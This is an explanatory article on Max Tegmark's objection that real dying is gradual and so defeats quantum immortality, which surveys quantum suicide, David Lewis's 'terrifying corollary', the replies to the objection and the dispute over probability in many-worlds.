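# Tegmark's gradual-death objection to quantum immortality

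## Quantum suicide and the step to quantum immortality

Quantum immortality is the claim that, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, a person should expect to go on having experiences no matter what danger they face. It grew out of quantum suicide, a thought experiment in which a quantum event decides, abruptly and repeatedly, whether an observer lives or dies. The best-known version appears in the cosmologist Max Tegmark's *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (1997). Tegmark is also known for objecting to quantum immortality on the grounds that real dying is gradual, but he made that objection later and elsewhere, and accounts of the subject often conflate it with his thought experiment. Writers on both sides of the dispute agree that the argument gives no reason to risk one's life.

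### One measurement, two branches

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a wavefunction, which changes smoothly over time according to the Schrödinger equation. Textbook accounts add a second process called collapse, in which a measurement makes the wavefunction jump at random to one of the possible outcomes. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed dropping collapse. Tegmark states the many-worlds interpretation as a single postulate, that every isolated system obeys the Schrödinger equation. The universe is an isolated system, so the whole universe, including its observers, obeys the equation.

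Take a silver atom, whose spin a detector can find either "up" or "down" along some axis. Before the measurement the atom can be in a superposition of the two, written α|up⟩ + β|down⟩, where the numbers α and β are the amplitudes. An observer then looks at the detector. The Schrödinger equation carries each part forward separately, and the result is

α|up⟩|observer who saw up⟩ + β|down⟩|observer who saw down⟩

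Both terms are real on this view. Each contains an observer who has seen one definite result and remembers everything that led up to it. Each term is a branch, a part of the wavefunction that behaves as a separate world with its own definite history. Branches separate through decoherence, in which contact with air, light and surrounding matter rapidly stops the two terms from interfering with each other. Everett did not postulate a special instant at which the world splits.

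Each branch has a weight, called its measure, equal to the squared magnitude of its amplitude. This is |α|² for the first branch and |β|² for the second. Under the Born rule, the probability of an outcome equals its measure. If the amplitudes are equal, each branch has measure one half. If |α|² is 0.9, long runs of the experiment give "up" about nine times in ten, so counting the two possible outcomes doesn't give their probabilities.

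It is harder to say what probability means in a theory where everything possible happens. Tegmark distinguishes the outside view, in which one wavefunction evolves without randomness, from the inside view of an observer within it. After n measurements with equal amplitudes there are 2ⁿ branches, each containing an observer with a different record of ups and downs. As n grows, almost all of these records are about half ups and look like a series of fair coin flips. For readers who think probability requires ignorance, Tegmark borrows a thought experiment from the physicist Lev Vaidman. The observer sleeps through the measurement, and the outcome determines which of two identical rooms her bed is moved to. On waking, each of the two resulting observers can say that she has a 50% chance of being in the first room.

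Those two people are successors of the one who fell asleep. A successor is a later person in some branch who continues the present person's memories and mental life. It may be a mistake to ask which of them is really her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that the question has no good answer and that identity is not what matters when a person divides. The argument about death does not require settling this, only assuming that a person may look forward to a successor's experiences as she would to her own.

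### Tegmark's ten trials

Tegmark wrote his paper for the proceedings of an August 1997 workshop, where many-worlds received 8 of the 48 votes in an informal poll and the Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional view with collapse, received 13. He circulated the paper that September, and it appeared in print in 1998. Most of it defends many-worlds against standard criticisms. Near the end, he observes that the leading interpretations use the same method to calculate what an observer will perceive, which explains why working physicists care so little about the choice between them. He then asks whether any experiment possible with current technology could distinguish many-worlds from collapse, and says he can think of only one.

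In the quantum suicide thought experiment, a device repeatedly measures the spin of a particle whose amplitudes for "up" and "down" are equal. On "up" it makes an audible click. On "down" it kills the observer if she is exposed to it, within about 0.01 seconds, which is well below the timescale of human perception. She watches the first ten trials from safety, and under every interpretation of quantum mechanics she should expect an irregular mixture of the two outcomes. She is then exposed to the device for the next ten trials.

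If collapse is real, she has an even chance of dying each time. She should expect perhaps a click or two and then nothing, and her chance of hearing all ten clicks is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If many-worlds is true, the state after the first trial is

(1/√2) ( |up⟩|alive, heard a click⟩ + |down⟩|dead⟩ )

and only one of the two terms contains anybody with perceptions. Tegmark reasons that exactly one observer has perceptions both before and after the event, and that the event is too fast to notice, so she will hear the click "with 100% certainty". The same reasoning applies to each later trial. Having heard ten clicks, she concludes that she has ruled out collapse at a confidence level of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, about 99.9%, and further trials would raise the figure as high as she liked.

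The argument depends on the device's speed. If there were a delay of a second or two, the "down" branch would briefly contain a conscious woman who knew the result and knew she was about to die. Two successors would then have experiences after the measurement, and "exactly one observer" would be false.

The 99.9% figure comes from comparing the probability of ten clicks under each theory, which is 1 in 1,024 with collapse and 1 without it. But the probability of 1 does not follow from the Schrödinger equation or the unmodified Born rule. The branch with ten clicks has a measure of 1/1,024 under many-worlds too, and ten clicks become certain only if one excludes every branch in which the observer is dead.

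Only the observer has grounds for leaving out the branches in which she dies. An assistant who stands by in safety has living successors in every branch, so he applies the Born rule in the usual way and should expect to see her die, whichever theory he believes. Branches with a combined measure of 1,023/1,024 contain her death and any grief that follows. In the remaining branch he sees her survive, but this had a probability of 1 in 1,024 on either theory, so it gives him no evidence about which is true. Her report adds none, because he already knew that she had heard ten clicks. Tegmark accepts both consequences, noting that the assistant perceives the observer to be dead in almost all terms of the final state and that a survivor could never convince anyone else.

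Tegmark's 1998 paper does not contain the gradual-death objection or discuss ordinary death from illness, accident or old age. A deathbed comes up only in a closing remark about a genie who would answer a dying physicist's question on condition that the answer stayed secret. Tegmark expressed doubts about extending the result in later statements, including a note on his website that Colin Bruce's *Schrödinger's Rabbits* (2004) reproduces. Anyone working from the 1998 paper alone will therefore count him as a believer, which is a fair reading of that paper. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a preprint from October 2025, cites the paper and makes Tegmark its leading example of an "immortalist". It contrasts him with the "mortalists" Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace, who also accept many-worlds but do not think it implies immortality.

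The idea was also older than Tegmark's version. The physicist Euan Squires described a quantum form of Russian roulette in 1986, the roboticist Hans Moravec published the idea independently in 1987, and Bruno Marchal did so in 1988. Squires's version already contained the whole argument. As *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* summarises it, nobody can observe their own instant death, so survival is the only outcome the player can observe, and its probability from the player's point of view is 1. Everett himself published nothing on the subject, and his biographers disagree about whether he privately believed it.

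### The survivors-only rule

It is easy to confuse the claim that some branch always contains a surviving successor with the claim that a person should expect to find herself there. *Expecting Immortality* (2007), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, separates the two. If there is no collapse, people are immortal in the sense that some branch always continues, but they also "die a lot", since a great many branches end. The physics doesn't settle whether anyone should ever expect to die. That depends on whether a person may spread her expectations over branches where she has no further experiences, or must confine them to the branches where she survives.

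Under the survivors-only rule, one should divide one's expectations only among branches where one has a conscious successor. Fatal branches are given an expectation of zero, and the rest are scaled up to sum to one. If branch i contains a conscious successor and has measure mᵢ, its expectation is mᵢ/M, where M is the total measure of all such branches. The philosopher Peter J. Lewis described this step in 2000, using the case of a person shut in a box with Schrödinger's cat, whose survival depends on whether an atom decays. The person's chance of coming out unharmed is 50% before the adjustment and 100% after it. Lewis presented this as an absurd consequence of the theory, and therefore as a reason to doubt it.

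When a danger can injure as well as kill, the survivors-only rule raises the probability of injury that a person should expect. Suppose that a danger has a 90% chance of killing her, a 9% chance of leaving her badly injured and a 1% chance of leaving her unharmed. The surviving branches have a total measure of 0.10. Under the rule, she should be certain that she will live, and she should expect to be badly injured with a probability of 0.09/0.10, or 90%, instead of the ordinary 9%. The rule removes death from her expectations and divides its probability among the other outcomes in proportion to their original probabilities, so most of it goes to injury.

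The rule is an addition to quantum mechanics, so someone who accepts many-worlds can reject it. In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, David Papineau compares it with the obvious alternative of weighing every outcome by its probability, whether or not one has a successor there to experience it. Under that alternative, many-worlds leads to exactly the same choices as conventional thinking, including in matters of life and death. The choice between the two rules is part of the dispute over probability.

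The appeal of the survivors-only rule is easiest to see in a case without quantum mechanics. *Expecting Immortality* imagines a person who splits like an amoeba into two, one of whom dies before ever waking. It seems the original person can look forward only to the life of the other. The post then changes the case so that the doomed twin wakes first and sees what is about to happen. The fatal branch now counts, because the original person should partly expect to have that brief experience and nothing after it.

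### David Lewis: every death, not just the quantum kind

Tegmark's observer faces a purpose-built device. The philosopher David Lewis removed that restriction in his argument about death in "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?", a lecture he gave in Canberra in June 2001. Lewis, who was not related to Peter J. Lewis but corresponded with him about the argument, died that October. The lecture was published in 2004.

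1. Every cause of death works through physical processes that quantum mechanics governs. If there is no collapse, each of them leaves some branch, perhaps of minute measure, in which the person survives.
2. Being dead is not an experience. It "should never be expected to any degree at all", in Lewis's words.
3. A person facing branches of life and death should therefore divide her expectations among the branches in which she lives.
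4. So she should expect to survive every danger she ever meets, without end.
5. Survival does not bring good health with it. She should expect to go on living in a worsening condition.

Lewis called the last step the "terrifying corollary". In *Should we fear quantum torment?*, Aranyosi (2012) restates it as the prospect of living forever in an increasingly damaged state that barely sustains life, but argues that the true prospect is much more reassuring.

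The first premise requires only that survival have a nonzero amplitude. A blood clot is made of particles, and those particles have some amplitude to move so that the clot never lodges in an artery. That amplitude can be arbitrarily small, because the third step discards the measure of all the fatal branches and rescales the rest. The same rescaling produces the fifth step. With the odds used above, nine injured survivors to each unharmed one, a person who went through five such dangers would expect to come out of all five unharmed with probability 1 in 100,000. Old age is a long series of dangers of this kind, and the branches in which a failing body just manages to hold on have far more measure than those in which it recovers its youth.

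David Lewis told Peter J. Lewis in a letter of April 2001 that he had believed the central thought since about 1960, when he read a magazine story about a company that claimed to sell travel by matter transmitter. The company actually copied its customers and killed the originals. David Lewis thought this hardly wicked, so long as the killing was immediate and caused no unpleasantness, because the customer should anticipate the experiences of the copy who arrives. The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* reproduces the letter, in which he wrote that "one surviving branch is good enough".

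Lewis did not advocate many-worlds, and leaned towards a theory in which collapse really happens. Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, reports that the lecture's broader complaint was that the interpretation's treatment of probability is confused. Lewis's argument about death concerned only what a believer in many-worlds ought to expect. According to Papineau, he took the result as a reason to wish the theory false, but pointed out that this is no reason to believe it false.

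The matter-transmitter story and Tegmark's device both involve instant death, which leaves the doomed branch no time for any experience. Lewis's first premise also covers deaths from cancer and heart failure, which take weeks or years. His second premise concerns only being dead, not the long period of dying before it, when the person still has experiences but, as Tegmark later stressed, less and less awareness.

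## Tegmark's objection: real dying is gradual

Tegmark's device kills a fully alert observer before she can notice anything. He later pointed out that illness and old age rarely kill so suddenly. A failing brain passes through many intermediate states, and a person in any of them is still aware, but less than before. Someone who dies this way should therefore expect her awareness to fade, even if she accepts everything in the original thought experiment.

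### From a web page to a book

Tegmark raised the objection on his website, in answers to readers' questions about his work, and the wiki article *Quantum suicide* quotes the main passage. He wrote that the argument for immortality is flawed because there is "a whole continuum of states of progressively decreasing self-awareness" between being alive and being dead. He suspected that in old age his brain cells would gradually give out, that he would stay conscious of himself but less and less so, and that his death would be an anticlimax, rather like an amoeba's.

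Articles in *New Scientist* and *Scientific American* had brought Tegmark a lot of correspondence about quantum suicide, and he posted a cautionary note in response. *Schrödinger's Rabbits* reproduces it, so the note dates from 2004 at the latest. It sets three criteria for a successful experiment:

1. A quantum event must decide the outcome, so that the observer really enters a superposition of dead and alive.
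2. The device must kill her, or at least knock her out, faster than she could become aware of the result.
3. It must be virtually certain to kill her, and not merely injure her.

Tegmark added that most accidents and common causes of death fail to meet all three. Bruce also gives Tegmark's reason for not fearing that he will live forever. A person cannot experience a branch from which she is absent, but she can enter one in which her thinking is slower and her memory worse. This happens gradually in old age, and quickly but not instantly when something more immediate makes her unconscious. This summary is in Bruce's words, although some later accounts quote it as Tegmark's.

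Tegmark brought the two pieces together in *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014), where chapter 8 has consecutive sections called "Quantum Suicide" and "Quantum Immortality?". He repeats the criteria and concludes that "you won't feel immortal after all". He also links gradual dying to the criterion about speed: "What makes the quantum suicide work is that it forces an abrupt transition."

That sentence assumes that quantum suicide works when the transition is abrupt. Yet some accounts report that Tegmark no longer believes survival is certain even in the ideal case. The supposed reason, for which *Quantum suicide* cites the 2014 book, is that the surviving observer has a much lower measure than the observer who began the experiment. If people are less likely to find themselves where their measure is low, the observer is less likely to find herself among the survivors.

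*Tegmark's Vast Math*, a review of the book on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports instead that Tegmark still thinks a person who survives many rounds should come to believe in many-worlds. This fits badly with the reported change of mind, because surviving counts as evidence for many-worlds only if many-worlds made survival certain. Both reports could be accurate if they describe different parts of the book, since accounts of the change cite the eleventh chapter, on time, as well as the eighth. The review also mentions Tegmark's suspicion that physicists embrace infinity too eagerly. If this applied to amplitudes too, and they could not become arbitrarily small, a long enough series of dangers might leave no surviving branch.

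The evidence that Tegmark fully retracted is therefore mixed, but his doubts about ordinary death are well documented. Mark William O'Brien's *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* can consistently call him an immortalist, because O'Brien applies the word to people who expect to survive a quantum suicide experiment, and someone can expect that and still expect to die of old age.

### How ordinary deaths fail the criteria

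The requirement of a quantum trigger excludes fewer deaths than it seems to. It does exclude a device that kills the observer if the millionth digit of pi is odd. That digit is the same in every branch, so if it is odd, she dies in nearly all of them, and the intended even split doesn't occur. But few accidents depend on anything so fixed. Bruce doubts the criterion because chaotic processes, such as the tumbling of balls in a lottery machine, rapidly amplify tiny quantum differences into visible ones. Similarly, when a pedestrian steps in front of a truck, one extra photon reaching her retina might have been enough to make her look up. If Bruce is right, many everyday dangers do split a person into living and dead branches, much as David Lewis assumed.

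Illness and ageing kill too slowly to meet the speed requirement. A patient with advanced cancer may know for months that she is dying, and she is conscious in the branches where the disease will kill her as well as in those where it won't. Many accidents are also too slow, because a driver who skids towards a wall has time to see it. Bruce adds a case in which a machine kills the losers of a lottery a few minutes after the draw, and a player keeps the television off to avoid learning the result. She already exists in both winning and losing branches, and Bruce says that in her place he would be terrified and would want to be under deep anaesthesia. Avoiding the result for a few minutes is a poor substitute for a device that kills too fast for anyone to learn it.

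The requirement of near-certain death is harder to meet than it looks, even for a purpose-built machine. Bruce takes a lottery with a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a machine that fails 1% of the time, leaving a losing player injured or brain-damaged. Among the branches where the player lives, injured losers outweigh healthy winners by

0.01 / 0.00000001 = 1,000,000 to 1

For a healthy win to be a hundred times more likely than an injured loss, the machine's failure rate would have to be below 1 in 10 billion. Bruce doubts that anyone has ever built a comparable machine that reliable. Falls, crashes and infections are far less reliably fatal.

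Failing this last test still leads to quantum immortality, in the injured form that frightened Lewis. Tegmark's reply is comforting because he claims that awareness itself fades.

### The argument in steps

Tegmark presented the objection informally. It can be set out as follows:

1. The survivors-only rule removes a branch from a person's expectations only if she has no conscious successor there.
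2. In ordinary dying, awareness declines through many intermediate states.
3. A person in one of these states is still conscious, so she counts as a successor of the more alert person she was before.
4. At each stage, the branches in which her awareness declines a little further have far more measure than those in which it holds steady or recovers.
5. She should therefore expect to be a little less aware at the next stage, and the same reasoning applies again once she gets there.

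Tegmark accepts the survivors-only rule but argues that it makes little difference to a dying person. The rule removes no branches until her awareness reaches zero in some of them, so until then her expectations match the ordinary probabilities. By the time the rule removes any branches, she has hardly any awareness left to preserve.

This is easier to check with a small model in which awareness has four levels, from 3 (fully alert) to 0 (none). Each hour, awareness drops by one level in branches with nine tenths of the measure and stays the same in the other tenth. Once it reaches 0, it stays there. A person who starts at level 3 is still there after three hours only in branches where her awareness never dropped, which have measure 0.1³, or 0.001. She is at level 2 in branches where it dropped exactly once. The drop can come in any of the three hours, so these branches have measure 3 × 0.9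 × 0.1², or 0.027. The other figures can be calculated the same way.

| Level after three hours | Measure | Expectation under the survivors-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.027 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 0.243 | 89.7% |
| 0 | 0.729 | excluded |

The branches with any awareness have a combined measure of 0.271, and level 1 accounts for about 90% of it. The rule raises her chance of staying fully alert from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 271, but she should still expect to be barely aware.

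These figures come from applying the rule once, at the end of the three hours. If she applies it every hour, her expectation of being at level 1 rises to 97.2%, because the rule then still counts everyone who had sunk to level 1 by the second hour. Awkwardly, the answer depends on when she applies the rule, but the model predicts fading either way.

### The last step

After ten hours, the branches with any awareness have a combined measure of about 1 in 2.7 million, and level 1 makes up 97.6% of it. Over the next hour, nine tenths of the measure at level 1 goes to level 0. The survivors-only rule excludes that nine tenths, so a person at level 1 is certain to stay there. The same happens every hour, so under this rule she should expect to lose most of her awareness and then keep the rest forever. The model has replaced Tegmark's abrupt death from full alertness with an abrupt death from near-unconsciousness,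 and the rule gives the same result for both.

One way to avoid this is to deny that there is a last step. Suppose that each hour, again with measure 0.9, awareness halves instead of dropping by a level. After ten hours, a typical branch contains a person with about 1/500 of her original awareness. No branch reaches zero, so the survivors-only rule excludes none of them, and she should expect to fade without limit. This is close to what Tegmark describes. But a brain has a finite number of cells, and a dead brain presumably has no awareness. *Quantum suicide* argues that because consciousness emerges from the interplay of neurons, there is no cutoff at which a damaged brain suddenly stops being "you". That may be true, but awareness can still run out without a sharp boundary, just as removing grains from a heap of sand eventually leaves something that isn't a heap, even though nobody can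 name the number of grains at which it stops being one.

The other way out is to accept that some faint awareness remains and hold that it amounts to almost nothing. Being stuck for ever at level 1, a state dimmer than the edge of sleep, might differ so little from being dead that it is no reason for hope or fear. This seems reasonable, but the faint states still have to count in full when the person divides up her expectations. If she decided that level 1 was too dim to contain a successor, the survivors-only rule would exclude it along with level 0. Only levels 2 and 3 would remain, with a combined measure of 0.028, and she should then give level 2 a probability of 96%. Discounting the faint states would therefore make her expect to stay more alert. The objection succeeds only if a barely conscious person counts as her successor but has too little experience to matter.

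In a playful blog post, *You Will Never Die*, the physicist Chad Orzel (2011) raises a different difficulty. He grants that biological processes aren't simple quantum choices between two outcomes, but argues that they are built up from countless such choices. There should then be a branch where a remarkable run of luck keeps him conscious while everyone around him fades. The model contains such a branch, where awareness never drops, with measure 0.001. Tegmark doesn't need to deny that it exists. Under the survivors-only rule, a person should have a 0.4% expectation of ending up there. She could be confident of it only if she had some reason to ignore the branches where she is still conscious but less alert.

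### A brain that fails in parts

The objection is most convincing for deaths that take hours or years, but a version from the philosopher of physics David Wallace might also cover sudden ones. According to *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, Wallace starts from the idea that consciousness has no single location in the brain and is presumably a property of a sufficiently large group of neurons. If a truck has just crushed the right half of someone's brain, the left half still has some consciousness and can continue into that branch. A group of 1,000 neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, can continue into a branch where the rest of the brain is gone. Consciousness may be unable to end all at once, but it can dwindle until practically nothing is left.

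This version removes the assumption that a whole person either enters a branch or doesn't, but it has trouble with fast deaths. A truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour covers the width of a head in about 0.01 seconds, roughly the time Tegmark's device takes to kill. If that is too short for the observer in his experiment to perceive anything, it is also too short for half a brain to have an experience. A half-destroyed brain that never has an experience isn't a conscious successor, so the survivors-only rule would exclude it. The 1,000 neurons also raise the problem of the last step again, because if consciousness needs a large enough group of neurons, some groups are too small to have any.

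Wallace's version works better for a stroke or a slow loss of oxygen, where parts of the brain may stop working minutes apart. It helps explain how awareness could come in degrees in such cases, since a person can lose memory, speech or part of her vision while her other mental functions continue.

### Falling asleep

The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre makes a related argument from everyday experience in *Cosmological Koans* (2019). If consciousness were either on or off, and a person could only find herself in branches where it was on, she should never expect to fall asleep or lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. If an anaesthetic injection works on a patient in all but a billionth of the measure, then under a strict survivors-only rule, which requires a conscious successor at every moment, she should be certain that she will lie awake on the operating table. *Quantum suicide* calls the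 bedtime version of this "quantum insomnia" and notes that it doesn't happen. Anyone who has woken with most of the night missing has had an experience that she should not have expected under the strict rule.

Aguirre answers that these states greatly diminish mental activity without abolishing it. A drowsy person can then expect to fall asleep, because the sleeper still has some dim awareness. He thinks the same would apply to most deaths, even those that look sudden from outside. If there is anything to the quantum suicide effect, a dying person is more likely to slip into a reduced state of consciousness than to stay fully awake through some very improbable event. Sleep supports this fairly well, since people dream and respond to noises. Deep anaesthesia is less clear, because patients usually remember nothing of it, which could mean either that they had no experiences or that they formed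 no memories of them.

The argument from sleep is weaker against a looser rule, which requires only that a conscious successor exist at some later time. Someone who falls asleep tonight has successors who wake tomorrow, so the branches where she sleeps count in full and she should no longer expect insomnia. But the looser rule also weakens Tegmark's objection. A person who has faded to level 0 may have some branch of very small measure in which her brain recovers. If a gap in consciousness doesn't matter, she should expect to wake in that branch.

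## Replies from defenders of quantum immortality, and the dispute over probability

In Tegmark's objection, a person becomes barely aware and can then only fade further or die. A defender of quantum immortality can reply that a failing brain also recovers in some branches. This reply is stronger than one based on Orzel's branch of unbroken luck, because a late recovery comes after death has removed most of the competing branches.

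### Fading and then recovering

Take a person who has already sunk to the lowest level of awareness. Each hour she dies in branches with measure 0.9, stays as she is in branches with measure 0.09, and makes a lasting recovery in the remaining 0.01. After three hours, the branches where she is still at the lowest level have a measure of 0.09³, or 0.000729. Her recovery could have come in any of the three hours, so the recovered branches have a measure of

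0.01 + (0.09 × 0.01) + (0.09² × 0.01) = 0.010981

The two groups total 0.01171, and the recovered branches make up 94% of that. Under the survivors-only rule, she should expect to be well again, although recovery was unlikely in any given hour.

A recovery measure of 0.01 is high for a dying brain. The table shows the results for smaller values, if the measure for no change stays at 0.09 and the measure for death rises by as much as the measure for recovery falls.

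| Measure of recovery each hour | Recovered share of survivors after three hours | After six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.15% | 67% |

Making recovery rarer only delays the point at which recovered branches hold most of the surviving measure, because the faded branches lose about nine tenths of their measure every hour and the recovered ones lose none. Whether recovery lasts therefore matters more than its exact probability. Over long periods, the survivors-only rule gives the most weight to whichever condition has the lowest death rate. If machines can keep a deeply faded patient alive more reliably than a patient who has woken up in the same failing body, the faded branches may keep the larger share.

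The result also depends on when she applies the rule, as it did in the four-level example. If she applies it every hour, her expectation of recovering is 10% in each hour that she survives, but only 27% over three hours. With a recovery measure of 1 in a million, she would need about seven years of near-unconsciousness to reach even odds. Whichever way she applies the rule, defenders who give this reply accept that she will fade and dispute only that fading is the end.

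### Consciousness instead of life

Aranyosi grants David Lewis's premises for the sake of argument and attacks the "terrifying corollary". He thinks the argument depends on "consciousness, not life as such" (quoted in Alexey Turchin's 2018 article *Forever and Again*). He therefore places the relevant branching just before the person loses consciousness, whereas Lewis placed it just before death. On Aranyosi's account, someone who keeps crossing a dangerous road should expect to keep avoiding the cars, or at least never to be hit very hard. He calls this the comforting corollary. Lewis would instead have her survive each collision in a worse state.

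Counting only conscious successors offers limited comfort, because it rules out a coma but raises the expectation of being injured and awake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crash kills a person in branches with measure 0.90, puts her in a permanent coma in 0.07, leaves her injured but awake in 0.02, and leaves her unharmed in 0.01. If every living successor counts, she should expect the coma with a probability of 70%, injury while awake with 20%, and no harm with 10%. If only conscious successors count, her expectation of being unharmed rises to 33%, but her expectation of being injured and awake rises to 67%. Turchin makes the same objection with real conditions, such as cancer, depression, whole-body paralysis and locked-in syndrome, which can all last a long time without taking away consciousness.

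Moving the branching earlier also has a problem. In June 2012, Nick Prince opened an online discussion, *QTI and eternal torment*, about Aranyosi's paper, and another participant pointed out that a person can't foresee which branches are dead ends. A successor who is certain to die in an hour still counts until then, just as Tegmark's barely conscious successors do. This restricts the comforting corollary to injuries that knock a person out at once.

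Prince had a different worry, about patients who regain consciousness. Suppose a person never finds herself in a branch where she falls unconscious. An observer in that branch may still see her wake up with all her memories. The comforting corollary seems to imply that the woman who wakes is not a continuation of the patient who fell unconscious, which would be a strange thing to say.

Aranyosi's other outcome allows for long periods of unconsciousness. He argues that the more damaged a brain is, the less able it is to feel pain. People who emerge from a coma have amnesia, and patients in a minimally conscious state have shown no memory beyond recalling their own names. In the long run, a person might therefore expect what he calls a "momentary life", an endless life spent almost entirely unconscious, with very brief moments of awareness that she doesn't remember. He can't say which of his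 two outcomes has more measure, but he thinks that together they account for most of the branches in which anyone is aware.

Aranyosi's momentary life is close to Tegmark's view, since both leave a dying person with almost no experience to look forward to. It is a little less reassuring, because Tegmark's dying person fades towards nothing, while Aranyosi's keeps returning to consciousness. Aranyosi allows that these moments may be painful, and the dying person would feel the pain even though amnesia would prevent her from remembering it.

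### Lost memories and merging minds

Turchin defines immortality in terms of observer-moments, the shortest units of one observer's experience. A person is immortal if each of her observer-moments has at least one next observer-moment. The definition doesn't specify the next one's measure or require it to follow immediately in physical time.

Turchin treats a loss of awareness as a gap. He distinguishes the continuity of a person's memories from the continuity of her experience, and grants that illness can separate the two, since a patient may go on having experiences after forgetting who she is. But he argues that in some timeline she will regain her memories, as people do when they wake from a confused dream. He concludes that she will in some sense "jump over" the period of minimal consciousness, as a patient waking from anaesthetic finds that the operation is already over.

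The comparison works well for a complete blank, which contains no experiences to expect, but a long period of dim awareness does contain experiences, and the dimly aware successors have far more measure than the later ones who recover. To leave them out, Turchin would have to say that a successor with the right memories counts for more than one who directly continues the present experience. Someone could defend that view, but only with a theory of personal identity, and Turchin admits that nobody knows the correct one.

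He also uses memory loss to answer the complaint that survivors have less and less measure. Two women called Alice might live in different parts of a very large universe, with minds that differ only in that one remembers her first cup as green and the other as yellow. If both forget the cup, their minds become identical. If an exact copy of a person is that person, they are now one Alice with twice the measure. Each further bit of information forgotten doubles it again. Forgetting 1,000 bits multiplies it by about 10³⁰⁰, enough to make up for 1,000 rounds of quantum suicide at even odds. A dying mind could therefore gain measure as it became simpler.

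Turchin points out an absurd consequence: a person could increase her share of the universe by spending an evening hitting her head with a stone and losing more and more memories. He directs this against critics who want to multiply the value of every outcome by its measure, since they would have to consider this worthwhile. These critics can easily reply that the two Alices had a combined measure of 2 before they forgot the cup and still have a combined measure of 2 afterwards. The gain comes from relabelling them as one person, so a critic who counts by branches would find no gain. Turchin also doubts that merging happens between the branches of many-worlds, as opposed to between distant copies in a very large universe.

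Merging also makes it harder for lost memories to return. If no physical trace of the cup remains, an Alice who "regains" the memory is as likely to get yellow as green. After a loss of 1,000 bits, chance would restore the right set about once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts, and the other recovered patients would have somebody else's memories. A sleeper avoids this problem because her brain stores her memories overnight, but dementia destroys the cells that held them. Turchin responds to a similar problem, reconstructing the dead from incomplete records, by arguing that each faulty reconstruction would exactly match some other person, whose own world would produce copies of people from this one. That may maintain the number of copies, but it is very different from a patient recovering.

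### Deaths that leave no time to fade

The replies so far accept that awareness declines. In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (forthcoming in *Synthese*), O'Brien sets gradual deaths aside and looks for a realistic death as abrupt as the one Tegmark's device would cause.

His example is vacuum decay. Physicists have known since at least the 1970s that empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. If it isn't, a random quantum fluctuation could create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum at any time. The bubble would expand at the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming, and it would almost certainly destroy all life in its path. Vacuum decay therefore meets all three of Tegmark's criteria.

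Tegmark's objection doesn't apply to death by vacuum decay, because it is too abrupt. This doesn't help defenders show that people will survive cancer or old age, but it does mean that anyone who denies quantum immortality altogether needs an argument that applies to sudden deaths as well as slow ones.

### Expecting death at its ordinary probability

David Papineau, Lev Vaidman and David Wallace reject the survivors-only rule and hold that a person should expect to die in proportion to the measure of the branches where she dies. If they are right, the gradual-death objection isn't needed to refute quantum immortality. In the recovery example, their view gives the person a 98.8% probability of being dead after three hours and a 1.1% probability of having recovered, compared with 94% for recovery under the survivors-only rule. Their probabilities are the same whether or not she fades before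 dying.

Papineau considers the argument that fatal branches can be left out because only experiences have value, so an outcome without any is worth nothing. He replies that a person can reasonably care whether her secret garden will flourish after her death, even if nobody will ever enjoy it. More importantly, giving death a value of zero is different from leaving it out. If survival is worth 10 and death is worth 0, an even chance of death lowers the expected value to 5. The survivors-only rule keeps it at 10 by leaving the zero out of the average. Papineau adds that if outcomes without experiences didn't matter, people in a single world could ignore the risk of death too.

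He also accuses Peter J. Lewis of rescaling the probabilities too early. A person who comes out of the box with Schrödinger's cat can be 100% sure that she survived. This doesn't mean that she should have been sure before she got in, when branches with half of the total measure contained her death.

Vaidman reaches the same advice using what he calls the "measure of existence" of a world. In *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* (2001), he writes that the large measures of the worlds with dead successors are a good reason not to play quantum Russian roulette. He concedes that weighing worlds by their measure is harder to justify when death is instantaneous, since no successor wakes up in the fatal branch to wonder where she is. But he thinks it natural to apply the rule here too, since it works everywhere else.

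*Set Theory and Many Worlds* (2023) goes further and identifies the measure of existence with objective probability. In some branch, a smartphone turns into the likeness of a salamander, but its owner rightly ignores that branch when she makes plans because it is so improbable. On this view, a dying patient could ignore the branches in which she survives for centuries for the same reason. Improbable branches can still give some cause for worry, because if a medical treatment has a small chance of leaving a patient much worse off, many-worlds implies that one of her successors will certainly be in that position.

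Wallace argues from decision theory, the study of rational choice, and tries to derive the Born rule from general principles about consistent preferences. He argues that a person who prefers certain life to certain death must also prefer a gamble in which she lives in the high-measure branches and dies in the low-measure ones to the reverse gamble. The survivors-only rule would make her indifferent between the two gambles. Wallace admits that his objections are not a conclusive refutation, because death is philosophically complicated.

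In *Killer Collapse*, the philosopher Charles Sebens (2015) allows that expecting certain survival has some plausibility if death is immediate in every branch but one. But he argues that if there is any delay between branching and death, several copies of the person exist for a while, and only one of them will live. None of them has reason to be sure that she is the survivor, so the ordinary odds apply. The copies don't need time to think, because a survivor can work out afterwards how confident she should have been during the delay. By this standard, the 0.01 seconds that Tegmark's device takes to kill would be long enough for the ordinary odds to apply.

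Sebens illustrates this with two prisons, Alcatraz and Arkham, each with 100 cells. A coin toss sends a prisoner to one of them, and she sleeps in cell 27. During the night, poison gas fills 99 randomly chosen cells in Arkham and none in Alcatraz. If she wakes up, she should be about 99% confident that she is in Alcatraz. One prisoner was certain to survive in Arkham, but it probably wouldn't have been the one in cell 27. In the version closest to quantum branching, the 100 prisoners are copies who split from one person the day before.

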